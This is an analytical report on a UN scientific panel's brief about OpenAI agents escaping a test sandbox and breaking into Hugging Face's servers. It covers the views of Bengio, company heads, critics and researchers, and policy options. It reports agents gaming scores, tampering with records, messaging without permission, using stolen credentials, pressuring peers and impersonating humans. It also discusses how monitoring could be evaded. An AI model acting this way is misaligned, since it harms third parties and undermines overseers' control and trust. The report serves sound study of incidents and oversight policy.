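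The participants also wanted more data on how AI systems behave in use, and acknowledged that it would be hard to collect. Much of it belongs to the companies. To catch something like the message board at OpenAI, auditors would also need to see unreleased models during training. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, where the government opposes international authority over AI.

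## AI safety researchers and AI companies

The heads of two leading American AI companies asked the Security Council for common international standards a day after President Trump rejected international control of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke first at the meeting, wanted governments to go much further. All three agreed that the summer's events called for action, but most of their views predated the brief. Few safety researchers outside the panel appear to have responded publicly to the brief.

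### Bengio's case for acting now

Bengio told the Council that AI agents had recently taken "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He accepted that the future is uncertain and that people disagree about it, but argued that the possible harm is severe enough to justify acting anyway.

This reasoning holds without a precise probability, which the panel says nobody has, as long as the chance of disaster is more than negligible. The more burdensome the precaution, the higher that chance must be to justify it. Reporting incidents takes little effort, so even a small chance of disaster would justify it. Licensing every developer of frontier AI would delay useful products, so a government would want stronger evidence first. The break-in supports Bengio's case because it happened on real companies' systems, but it is little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

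He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse (by terrorists, for example), concentration of power, and loss of control. The brief deals mainly with the third, but a remedy for one threat can worsen another. If a licence requires months of expensive testing, the largest companies can afford it but their smaller rivals may not, so a scheme meant to prevent loss of control could concentrate power.

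Most of Bengio's proposals would make the brief's options mandatory. He said AI developers must report all security incidents, and governments should require liability insurance and license frontier AI, as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. The training requirement would have covered OpenAI's unreleased research models.

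Bengio's rule would also be hard to meet. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the experts would have to judge the sandboxes, the monitoring, the training method and perhaps a smaller version of the model. No safeguard is known to work perfectly, so if the experts demanded something close to proof, the rule would halt frontier training until somebody found a better method. If they accepted reasonable precautions, training could carry on much as before.

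His request for a common definition of AI incidents matters because organizations count them differently. This summer, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases, or about one per 47,000 runs, in which its models had left the test and intruded on real companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs of its own hacking test, or about one in 12. The difference does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's models were thousands of times safer, because the institute counted actions, Anthropic counted intrusions, and they examined different collections of tests. A shared reporting system would produce many more such mismatches unless everyone first agreed on what to count.

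Finally, Bengio proposed joint work on AI that is "safe by design", backed by international agreements. He seems to mean systems that developers can show will stay under human control, so people don't have to rely on catching bad behaviour afterwards. He told the Council he was working towards such systems. An agreement could fund that research, but it couldn't require companies to use safe-by-design methods until researchers find them.

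Bengio co-chairs the panel, so his view of its work is not independent. The published text of his speech mentions neither the panel nor the brief. He had been warning the Council for some time. In September 2025, before the panel had any members, he said that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the UN record of that debate.

### Safety researchers outside the panel

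Many people who work on AI safety had reached similar conclusions before the brief came out. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has considered loss of control to AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It calls the Hugging Face break-in the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they committed what would be a serious felony for a human. The panel is more cautious and does not say that humans lost control in July.

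80,000 Hours' main argument is about what could have happened. The agents attacked a technology company whose security team noticed them and locked them out, and nobody knows how a bank, a hospital or a government agency would have coped. Companies have already trained much more capable systems. 80,000 Hours thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The incident alone can't support that range, and the panel declined to offer one. The page also urges readers to move into AI safety careers, so it is partly a recruitment appeal.

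Its list of other incidents is stronger evidence. In May and June, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, where they shared answers to their tasks and ways to escape their sandboxes. OpenAI also confirmed an attack on RubyGems, a software service, two months before the one on Hugging Face, though it said the agents had carried out only "benign tasks". Together with the cases from Anthropic and the British institute, these incidents make it harder to dismiss the break-in as one company's bad luck. But Anthropic blamed its cases on a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator, and several of the incidents began in tests in which agents were instructed to hack something. The list shows that containment often fails in such tests, but it is weaker evidence about agents doing routine work such as booking flights or sorting invoices.

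The most detailed outside work came from METR and Redwood Research, whose three investigators had six days of supervised access at OpenAI. They found that 1,206 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and that over 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Muncaster's report *OpenAI* (2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. They did not investigate the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, for which the public still has only the company's account. The panel relied on METR's findings, so those findings do not independently support the brief.

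That reliance may also explain why specialists said little about the brief. By 21 September they had had almost four weeks to read the OpenAI and METR reports, so a summary for diplomats would have contained few facts that were new to them.

The clearest direct reaction from outside academics is a critical article by Tucker and colleagues, who question why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated agents as a new class of risk. They want governments to act, but on different grounds from Bengio's. They argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour "already suffices as grounds for action", so nobody needs to settle whether AI might escape human control. This helps when experts disagree so widely, because a court can decide who should pay for a break-in without deciding whether humanity is in danger. But courts mostly act after a loss, so liability would help little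 if the first serious loss were too large to repair.

No prominent safety researcher appears to have publicly made the obvious complaint that the brief recommends nothing. Tucker and colleagues come closest, accusing the panel of sidelining liability in favour of technical fixes. The complaint should in any case be directed at the General Assembly, which set the panel's mandate.

Doubts about the UN's ability to help also predate the brief. After the Council's AI debate of September 2025, the Stimson Center, an American research institute, wrote that many of the UN's deliberative processes were designed "in an era of telegrams" and that AI evolves faster than diplomatic consensus can form. The panel's history partly supports this, since its members first met in person almost eight months after the Assembly created it. But it published the brief 26 days after OpenAI's full account of the incident,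 so a group of scientists who need nobody's approval can evidently work quickly at the UN.

### How OpenAI described the incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, but over the summer it concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This later explanation matches the panel's more serious concern, which better sandboxes alone would not resolve.

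In August the company called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed it to four patterns of misalignment, Muncaster reports. The agents gamed their scores, kept working on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Two of these patterns seem fairly simple to fix. Developers can give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible and look harder for hidden channels between sandboxes.

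The last pattern is more troubling because developers usually test agents one at a time. An agent might behave well alone and then adopt a bad goal after reading a message from another agent. Hundreds of agents could go wrong together for the same reason, so a company could not count on most of them staying honest and reporting the rest.

The phrase "warning shot" is convenient for OpenAI because it implies a miss, when the company's agents did get into Hugging Face's servers. By addressing the warning to the whole world, OpenAI also made its own failure sound like a shared problem. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer et al., 2026) argues that investigators who adopt such language risk making the company's defence for it.

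OpenAI also changed its practices. On 18 August it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Eight days later it said it had quarantined the main model's weights and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, and had concluded that isolated computing environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves. This conclusion is close to the panel's view of sandboxes, and it is a large change for OpenAI, which had earlier let agents run a message board for weeks.

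### What the companies asked the Council for

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that AI's most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", Reuters reported. He said governments accountable to their people should shape those decisions, and that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

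Their requests were modest compared with these warnings. The table lists the requests beside the closest options in the brief, using Xinhua's account of the speeches. It also includes the main request from Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

| Request | Speaker | Nearest option in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks | Altman | Independent scrutiny, though a standard does not settle who does the testing |
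| Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Altman | Incident reporting |
| Secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share new threats | Altman | Incident reporting |
| Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | None, since the ban concerns misuse by people |
| Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments | Amodei | Independent scrutiny |
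| Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control | Amodei | Independent scrutiny |
| Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Amodei | Incident reporting |
| Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Delangue | Incident reporting, in far more detail |

The considerable overlap with the brief is poor evidence of influence. Neither Altman nor Amodei mentioned the panel or the brief in the reported parts of their speeches. *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proposals for international standards on 21 September, the day the brief came out, so the company must have prepared them earlier. Incident reporting and outside testing are also the first ideas that most people would borrow from aviation or nuclear power.

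The panel discusses liability and insurance, and Bengio wanted insurance to be compulsory, but the reports of the two chief executives' speeches mention neither. Standards and reporting systems would take up some of a company's staff time, but liability could cost it a great deal of money after a bad incident, and insurers would charge it for the risk even in years without one.

The requests also leave open who would judge evidence of safety and which incidents would have to be reported. Altman's rule that companies need strong evidence of safety before they build a system would be much harder to meet if outsiders judged the evidence, as Bengio proposed, than if each company judged its own. Amodei's notification system would cover incidents "significant to global security", which would hardly have included the first note that an OpenAI agent left in May, asking for a missing file, or an early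 message board. Bengio's duty to report *all* security incidents would be more likely to catch a problem while it was small, but it would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports unless somebody sorted them.

Amodei had asked for more elsewhere. In an essay in June, he called for mandatory third-party tests and said governments should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. In September, he also wanted independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier companies, Roytburg reports. His list for the Council was narrower, probably because the United States and China could each veto a resolution, and a ban on AI-designed bioweapons is one of the few limits both might accept.

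Delangue, whose company was the victim of the break-in, disagreed with the other two about what to fear. He thought the biggest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned against science-fiction imagery and describing AI as if it were human, and he did not want fear to drive decisions. He proposed openness as the remedy. After the break-in, he had demanded "radical transparency" from OpenAI, including complete traces of what its agents did, and had asked for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

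Full traces would let outside researchers check OpenAI's account and look for warning signs in their own systems. They would also contain usable methods for breaking into servers, so a developer could not safely publish them until the servers' owners had fixed the flaws. Sharing them first with a vetted group would solve part of the problem, though the public would again have to trust a few insiders.

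### Asking for rules while building

Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026) quotes the Associated Press as writing that the company heads had "pleaded" with the UN to regulate the technology they were designing. Altman and Amodei could also stop making their products if they believe these might endanger humanity.

The companies usually answer that if one of them slowed down alone, it would lose customers, staff and influence to competitors that may be less careful, and the same dangerous systems would arrive a few months later. On this view, only a government can slow everyone at once. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 80,000 Hours. Amodei appealed to the companies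 themselves in a September essay, which Altman backed.

Bengio rejected the excuse in front of both men. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he told the Council. "They can." He said the race resulted from the companies' own choices. OpenAI's conduct in August gives him some support, since it slowed its development without waiting for a treaty or a law. But it did so after a public embarrassment and to repair its own systems. Few companies would hold back for years while a rival took their customers. Bengio himself added that "we shouldn't count on it", so he and the companies both ask governments for rules, though they disagree about whom to blame in the meantime.

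Six days after the meeting, a New York Times investigation made the companies' position harder to defend. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces its main findings. Two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called for OpenAI's management to be replaced. The findings are hard to reconcile with the standard that Altman had just recommended to the Council. They also suggest how a race between companies can lead one of them to skip a precaution to meet its release date.

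Some critics doubt the warnings themselves. Tucker and colleagues accuse AI companies of using failures of testing and oversight to hype their models, because a product that can escape its controls sounds powerful. Bengio told the Council that he understood the suspicion of a marketing stunt, but that independent experts had validated the behaviour. A stunt would also have carried legal and political risks. Nguyen and colleagues note that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. A company can still exploit a real failure, and OpenAI's investors may have found the agents' skill more impressive than alarming.

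There is better reason to suspect that the companies favour rules that suit them. Testing and reporting have fixed costs, which a firm worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb more easily than a start-up or a university. Strict rules might also be hardest to meet for developers who publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall or monitor a model once strangers have downloaded it. These open models compete with the paid products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

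In July's debate over open models, companies' views of the danger closely matched their commercial interests. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, a group of companies published a letter urging the US government not to ban models with open weights. Perrigo reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, that OpenAI and Google added their names later, and that Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's signature was the main surprise. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing them. Open models are perhaps three to six months behind the best closed ones, and safety advocates worry because users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

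Altman replied to the charge of self-interest by saying that elected governments should make the important decisions. A company that only wanted to write its own rules would be less willing to say this, unless it doubted that governments would act. That doubt was reasonable at the Security Council, because the United States has a veto there and rejected new global structures at the same meeting. The companies could therefore ask the Council for regulation with little risk that it would soon impose any.

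Amodei's requests in the US were riskier. A government power to block new models could stop Anthropic's own products, as the delay to Mythos had shown, and Trump had responded to Amodei's September essay with a public threat. Anthropic might gain from rules that burden its rivals, but these risks gave it some reason to keep quiet, and Amodei spoke out anyway.

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a non-binding call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. Europe has legally binding reporting rules, but Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act and future incidents may not be. OpenAI could adopt a stricter reporting practice without waiting for the EU or the UN. In July Delangue asked it for the complete traces of its agents' activity, and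 its August account included selected parts of their reasoning.

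## Misaligned agents or a careless company

The panel says the break-in at Hugging Face happened because people overlooked basic security and because OpenAI's training methods gave its agents goals that nobody had assigned. On 6 October, two weeks after the brief came out, Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had focused on the agents and said too little about the company. In their view, the panel had presented corporate misbehaviour as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes".

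The difference matters for policy because governments already have ways to make companies more careful, but nobody knows how to guarantee that training won't produce unwanted goals.

### The critics' case and the panel's answers

Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief. They argue that choosing a case about agents, and treating it as a step towards loss of control, assumes from the start that the problem was specific to agents. It may instead have been a familiar failure of secure design that happened to involve them. The choice also draws attention away from the people who built the system and their incentives to be careful.

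The panel had an ordinary reason to choose this case, since few AI incidents have left such full public records. Bengio also says in the press release that it was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". But a well-documented case may not be typical. If the panel had started with a hospital chatbot that leaked files because someone left a database open, it would have had little reason to discuss goals.

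A conventional test script in the same sandbox would have done nothing with an accidental route to the internet. OpenAI's agents found the route, searched for passwords and used them, so the route alone does not explain the break-in. But if OpenAI's human contractors had done the same, few people would have thought the contractors' motives excused the company.

The critics' boldest claim is that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak or unenforced, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, took a similar view in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, saying the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the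 AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He accepted the word "rogue" in the sense of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense of a model with malicious goals of its own.

Part of this disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. As the panel uses the word, a system can be misaligned even when it does exactly what its training rewarded, because the reward may differ from what its developers intended. The critics are right that OpenAI chose the reward, but that does not show that the reward produced what OpenAI wanted.

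Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. They argue that the text agents produce shows only what output is plausible given the training data and the input, and is no evidence of intention. The panel writes, for example, that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", referring to the internal service from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages. It compares passages of the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already wants. It also describes agents as "recognising a safety conflict" and repeats their word "sacrifice" for risking their scores to help the group.

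The panel's defence is a note in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which it traces to corporate choices. The critics think the panel forgets this caution in the rest of the brief. Tech Policy Press published both their article and a similar complaint about the panel's July report, that definitions of AI should not omit the people who create it.

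The word "sacrifice" needs the most caution because it suggests altruism, and some of the agents had little to lose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes "recruiter" agents that looked for other agents with little of their working budget left and pressed them to run risky experiments. One recruiter told its target that the target had already spoiled its own chance of a score, so it would lose nothing by helping. Still, agents did carry out experiments that could end their own runs, and an investigator has to explain that behavior, whatever it is called.

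### What METR found about rule-breaking

METR's evidence counts against the idea that the agents simply lacked clear rules. Their instructions required them to use one particular flaw in the target software and stated that they would fail if they used another route. The agents discussed this limit at length and worked hard to get around it. Many also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and then joined the attack. METR found that they expected the attack to help the group's search for ways to cheat, and that they were generally inclined to help their peers.

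Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. This supports the misalignment reading, because such a high share suggests a common tendency rather than a few unusual runs. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only about 700 of them, at most a few per cent, joined the attack. The tendency seems to have emerged only in certain surroundings.

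Impossible tasks were a large part of those surroundings. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. They did not plan this, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Tucker and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which an agent has a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. The cheating also fits the panel's account, since a well-aligned agent would have reported that the task was impossible and stopped.

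### What the agents tried to hide

The panel wrote in its summary that agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. METR's findings support a narrower version of this claim. At least a fifth of the agents in its sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained successful alterations. All the alterations METR found were small tests. In the reasoning METR examined, agents aimed to fool only the automated scorer, never a human. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to avoid.

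This should somewhat reassure readers who picture agents plotting against their overseers, since doctoring a record to pass a test is much closer to ordinary exam cheating. But METR also mentions an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-sounding description, and calls this deceptive. A false record could also mislead a human investigator, even if the agent made it for a machine.

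Both readings can explain the tampering. The critics' reading is that OpenAI built a contest that seemed to be scored on appearances, so the agents focused on those. The panel's reading is that training produced systems that falsify evidence when this looks useful, and that may next find it useful to fool a safety monitor.

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited its investigation to what the agents did and wrote. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI handled the incident. A panel that relies on such an investigation will learn far more about the agents than about the company, which gives some support to the critics' complaint about emphasis.

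The investigators could not read all the records themselves either, so they left much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR warns that its analysis may be too charitable to the agents or make them look better coordinated than they were. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000.

### Evidence of carelessness

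Security specialists criticized OpenAI even before it published its full account. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that the company should probably have "air gapped" the test, which means cutting it off from every outside network. Stephen Casper of Harvard said that the system seemed neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. Steps that look harmless individually can together lead an agent into someone else's servers, and Casper was surprised that OpenAI had only now begun to judge an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each step alone.

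Saxe added that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. He said this sort of testing was "totally normal" but the models had become stronger. But normal practice can still be negligent. In a 1932 American case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most tugs at the time did not carry them.

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from the company itself. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but had not switched this monitoring on for the evaluations that led to the break-in. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, because spotting misbehaviour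 in one record is far easier than raising the right alarm across millions. OpenAI also made its estimate with hindsight. Even so, leaving the monitoring off was a human decision, and it meant the monitoring had no chance of catching the agents.

The sandbox is a less clear case. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. Although a company cannot repair flaws it doesn't know about, it can assume they exist and leave fewer connections for an agent to exploit, which was the point of Saxe's air gap.

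OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same benchmark could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT product. This result is the best single piece of evidence for the careless-company reading, because the company had the better setup and did not use it. It doesn't show that the underlying tendency had gone. If half of all runs had ended in a break-in, for example, a hundredfold drop would still leave about 100 break-ins in 20,000 runs. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and it may not have been the main research model, which OpenAI told METR it had locked away after the incident.

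The most damaging evidence of carelessness, the New York Times report that the employees' warnings were ignored, came out eight days after the brief, so the panel could not have known about it. Tucker and colleagues could have known about the report, but their argument does not depend on it.

### Evidence that training was at fault

OpenAI's account also contains the best evidence for the panel's more serious concern. During one training run that contributed to the main research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its hacking tests. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward.

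Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI believes this began when agents that had learned to cooperate on shared tasks kept cooperating on tasks where they were not allowed to. These tendencies therefore predated the July test.

OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to join, and others that argued against particular tactics. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Training had evidently taught these models something about rules, but other agents could persuade them to break those rules. The critics would say that a sensible company does not let hundreds of untested agents give one another orders, though OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing so.

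*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2 December 2026) explains how both readings could be true. Baum analyses an agent that is rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more on average, even after penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles.

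Suppose an agent earns 10 points for success and the honest route works one time in ten, so honesty earns 1 point on average. A forbidden route that works eight times in ten earns 8. If a monitor catches one violation in five and deducts 20 points each time, the average penalty is 4 points, so cheating still earns 4. If the monitor catches two in five, cheating earns nothing on average and honesty is the better choice. But if further training teaches the agent to halve its chance of getting caught, cheating earns 4 again. On an impossible task, honesty earns nothing, so cheating is the better choice whenever its average score is above zero.

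In this example, the company sets the rewards, the penalties and the quality of the monitor, so it is responsible for the outcome. But the agent still develops a tendency that the company did not want and that may carry over to other tasks. Baum argues that better monitoring helps but doesn't fix the underlying problem. He also doubts that separate alignment training is enough, because an agent that can tell this training from ordinary work may learn to respect the rules only during training. His paper analyzes incentives, so it shows that OpenAI's agents could have acquired their habits this way but not that they did.

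### Incidents elsewhere

According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated what their developers or users intended. This makes it harder to blame carelessness at OpenAI alone, but the companies use similar training methods and face similar pressure to hurry, so a careless industry would produce the same pattern. Tucker and colleagues also see the pattern across the industry, and attribute some of it to hype.

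That suspicion does not fit Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that agents in the institute's hacking tests created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. Hype and commercial haste cannot explain that case, though poor isolation still can.

Moody also describes how the OpenAI agents that took over a German-language wiki made some of their edits from an account they had registered under a name that looked identical to an administrator's, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Nobody knows why they did this. In these cases the agents were, in effect, passing themselves off as people, whereas the record-tampering METR studied was meant for a machine. The cases therefore give the panel's concern about concealment more support than METR's findings do alone.

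The wiki case supports the critics too. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it. He shares their dislike of the panel's word "rogue", because he finds it unhelpful to treat software as human, but he takes researchers' calls to slow AI development seriously.

OpenAI moved closer to the panel's view by November, when it concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The conclusion also suits OpenAI, because its earlier isolation looks less negligent if even good isolation cannot stop the danger.

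### What follows for policy

If the problem is a careless company, governments should require developers to isolate and monitor dangerous tests, report failures, and pay for the harm they cause. Governments should also fund research into how training produces unwanted goals and how to detect them if the problem is misaligned agents, and perhaps slow development of the most capable models until that research has caught up.

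Tucker and colleagues want to rely mainly on liability. The panel lists liability among its options but doubts that courts could apply it easily or that one company could cover the largest losses. Two legal commentaries published since then lend some support to each side. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wrote in October that companies could be held liable for their systems' conduct, but only after three changes to the law. On 2 December Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, found that essential gaps remained, especially for the companies that develop the models. Tucker and colleagues may well be right to favor liability, but the law is not yet adequate.

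Negligence law depends on victims being willing to sue. After the break-in, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for computing power instead of suing, so no court has decided whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

Whether a court has to decide between the two readings depends on the form of liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. It could use the misalignment reading as a defence, arguing that nobody knows how to prevent unwanted goals and that it did what any careful developer would have done. The critics' complaint about language therefore matters in practice, because the defence becomes easier the more mysterious the agents' behaviour sounds. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to activities such as blasting, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. A court would not have to decide between the two readings, and the developer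 could choose whether better sandboxes or better training was the cheaper way to avoid paying.

A rule that requires monitoring should also cover what companies do with the results. Baum warns that if a developer uses a monitor's alarms to penalise agents during training, the agents may learn to avoid the monitor. The pressure to avoid it is much weaker if the developer uses the alarms only to stop runs and alert staff. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' written reasoning.

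The panel and its critics disagree less than their tone suggests. The panel calls neglected security the "default interpretation" of the incident, and the critics do not object to studying the incident closely. Both have reason to support sealed test environments, outside access to records and prompt reporting. Some of OpenAI's fixes also address both sides' concerns. The company now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which removes a bad incentive it had created and discourages the behaviour that worries the panel.

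In Europe, both would want to know whether the law covers such tests. Küsters thinks the break-in probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Herbosch thinks it was reportable. Lawmakers could settle this without deciding why the agents broke in.

The choice between the two explanations mainly affects where money and time should go. If training is the main cause, a government that only sets security rules may feel safe until an agent finds a way around them. But if the main cause is carelessness, companies could use a long research programme as an excuse to delay precautions they could take this month.

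### What evidence would separate the readings

The most useful experiment would vary the model's surroundings and its training separately. Researchers could test the same model in a leaky sandbox and a well-sealed one, then repeat both tests with a version that had far fewer chances to be rewarded for cheating during training. If the second version rarely tried to break out of even the leaky sandbox, training would be the main cause. If both versions tried about equally often, the panel's emphasis on training would look mistaken. Researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes, because a well-sealed sandbox can stop a model that is trying to escape. OpenAI is best placed to run this experiment on its own models, though outsiders could try a smaller version on open models.

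A second experiment would give agents solvable tasks and an approved way to give up. Tucker and colleagues blame the break-in partly on the lack of legitimate options. If they are right, agents that have such options should mostly follow the rules. If agents still broke clear rules to save effort or get a slightly higher score, it would be much harder to argue that their designers had left them no other option.

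The argument about language can also be tested. Researchers could remove or change a passage in an agent's reasoning, such as a plan to fool the scorer, and see whether the agent then acts differently. If it usually does, the text helps produce the behaviour, and investigators are right to take it seriously whether or not the agent has a mind. If the agent behaves the same way, the critics would be right to warn against reading too much into such text.

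Evidence about the company would have to come from its records, which could show who knew about the message board in May, what it would have cost to switch on the monitors, and why managers let testing resume in July. METR has proposed that AI companies log every such incident and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including why the agents acted as they did. An inquiry into the company's decisions would need broader access than METR had at OpenAI, and perhaps a court order.

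Future incident counts will be harder to interpret. If recorded break-ins become rare after companies improve their isolation and monitoring, the critics will have a good case that carelessness was the main problem, unless agents have become better at hiding. To check, testers could secretly stage violations and measure how many the monitors catch.

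## The panel's independence and its tone

In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their four objections to the brief. By then a British news outlet had alleged that the panel was too close to people who had financed AI companies. The panel's tone also caused some confusion, because on the same day that it published a grave warning, three of its members criticised the way people talk about AI's dangers.

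### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September, four days after the brief came out, Byline Times published an investigation into the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, called the panel "supposedly independent" and alleged "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". Those companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the headline allegation concerns their funders, not payments from the companies to the panel.

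A panel member with "ties" to a foundation might sit on its board, or might run a laboratory that once took a grant from it. The donor's link to the AI company also matters. Someone who donated to OpenAI when it was a small nonprofit didn't get a stake in it, but someone who bought shares in Anthropic gets richer as the company grows. An expert who depends on that investor's grants has more reason to soften criticism of Anthropic than one who took a charity's money ten years ago.

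Ahmed's headline on the UN's reported acknowledgement puts only the word "conflicts" in quotation marks. A UN official could accept that some members have conflicts of interest, as any panel of working AI experts will, without accepting that these affected the findings. Other outlets do not appear to have followed up the story, and neither the UN nor the panel appears to have published a reply.

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks four donors for supporting its secretariat: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. The panel says it could not have done its work without them. The list does not show whether any of the four also financed an AI company.

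### What members must disclose

Members must disclose "all financial, professional, or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. They have the legal status of UN experts on mission, so each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A UN official told reporters in February that members are unpaid, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. The official expected the panel to exchange information with private AI laboratories and promised safeguards against conflicts of interest.

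Panel members are unpaid, so they rely on other jobs, some of them in the technology industry. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main employer is a large American technology company. Oweke wrote the analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, after negotiating on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be of governments but widely agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies, though he doubts that it can be.

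The rules require members to disclose their interests, but the public cannot see the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this their main complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published a week after the July report. They found no declarations of members' interests, no figures for what each donor gave and no account of any conditions attached. They added that this was "not evidence of capture".

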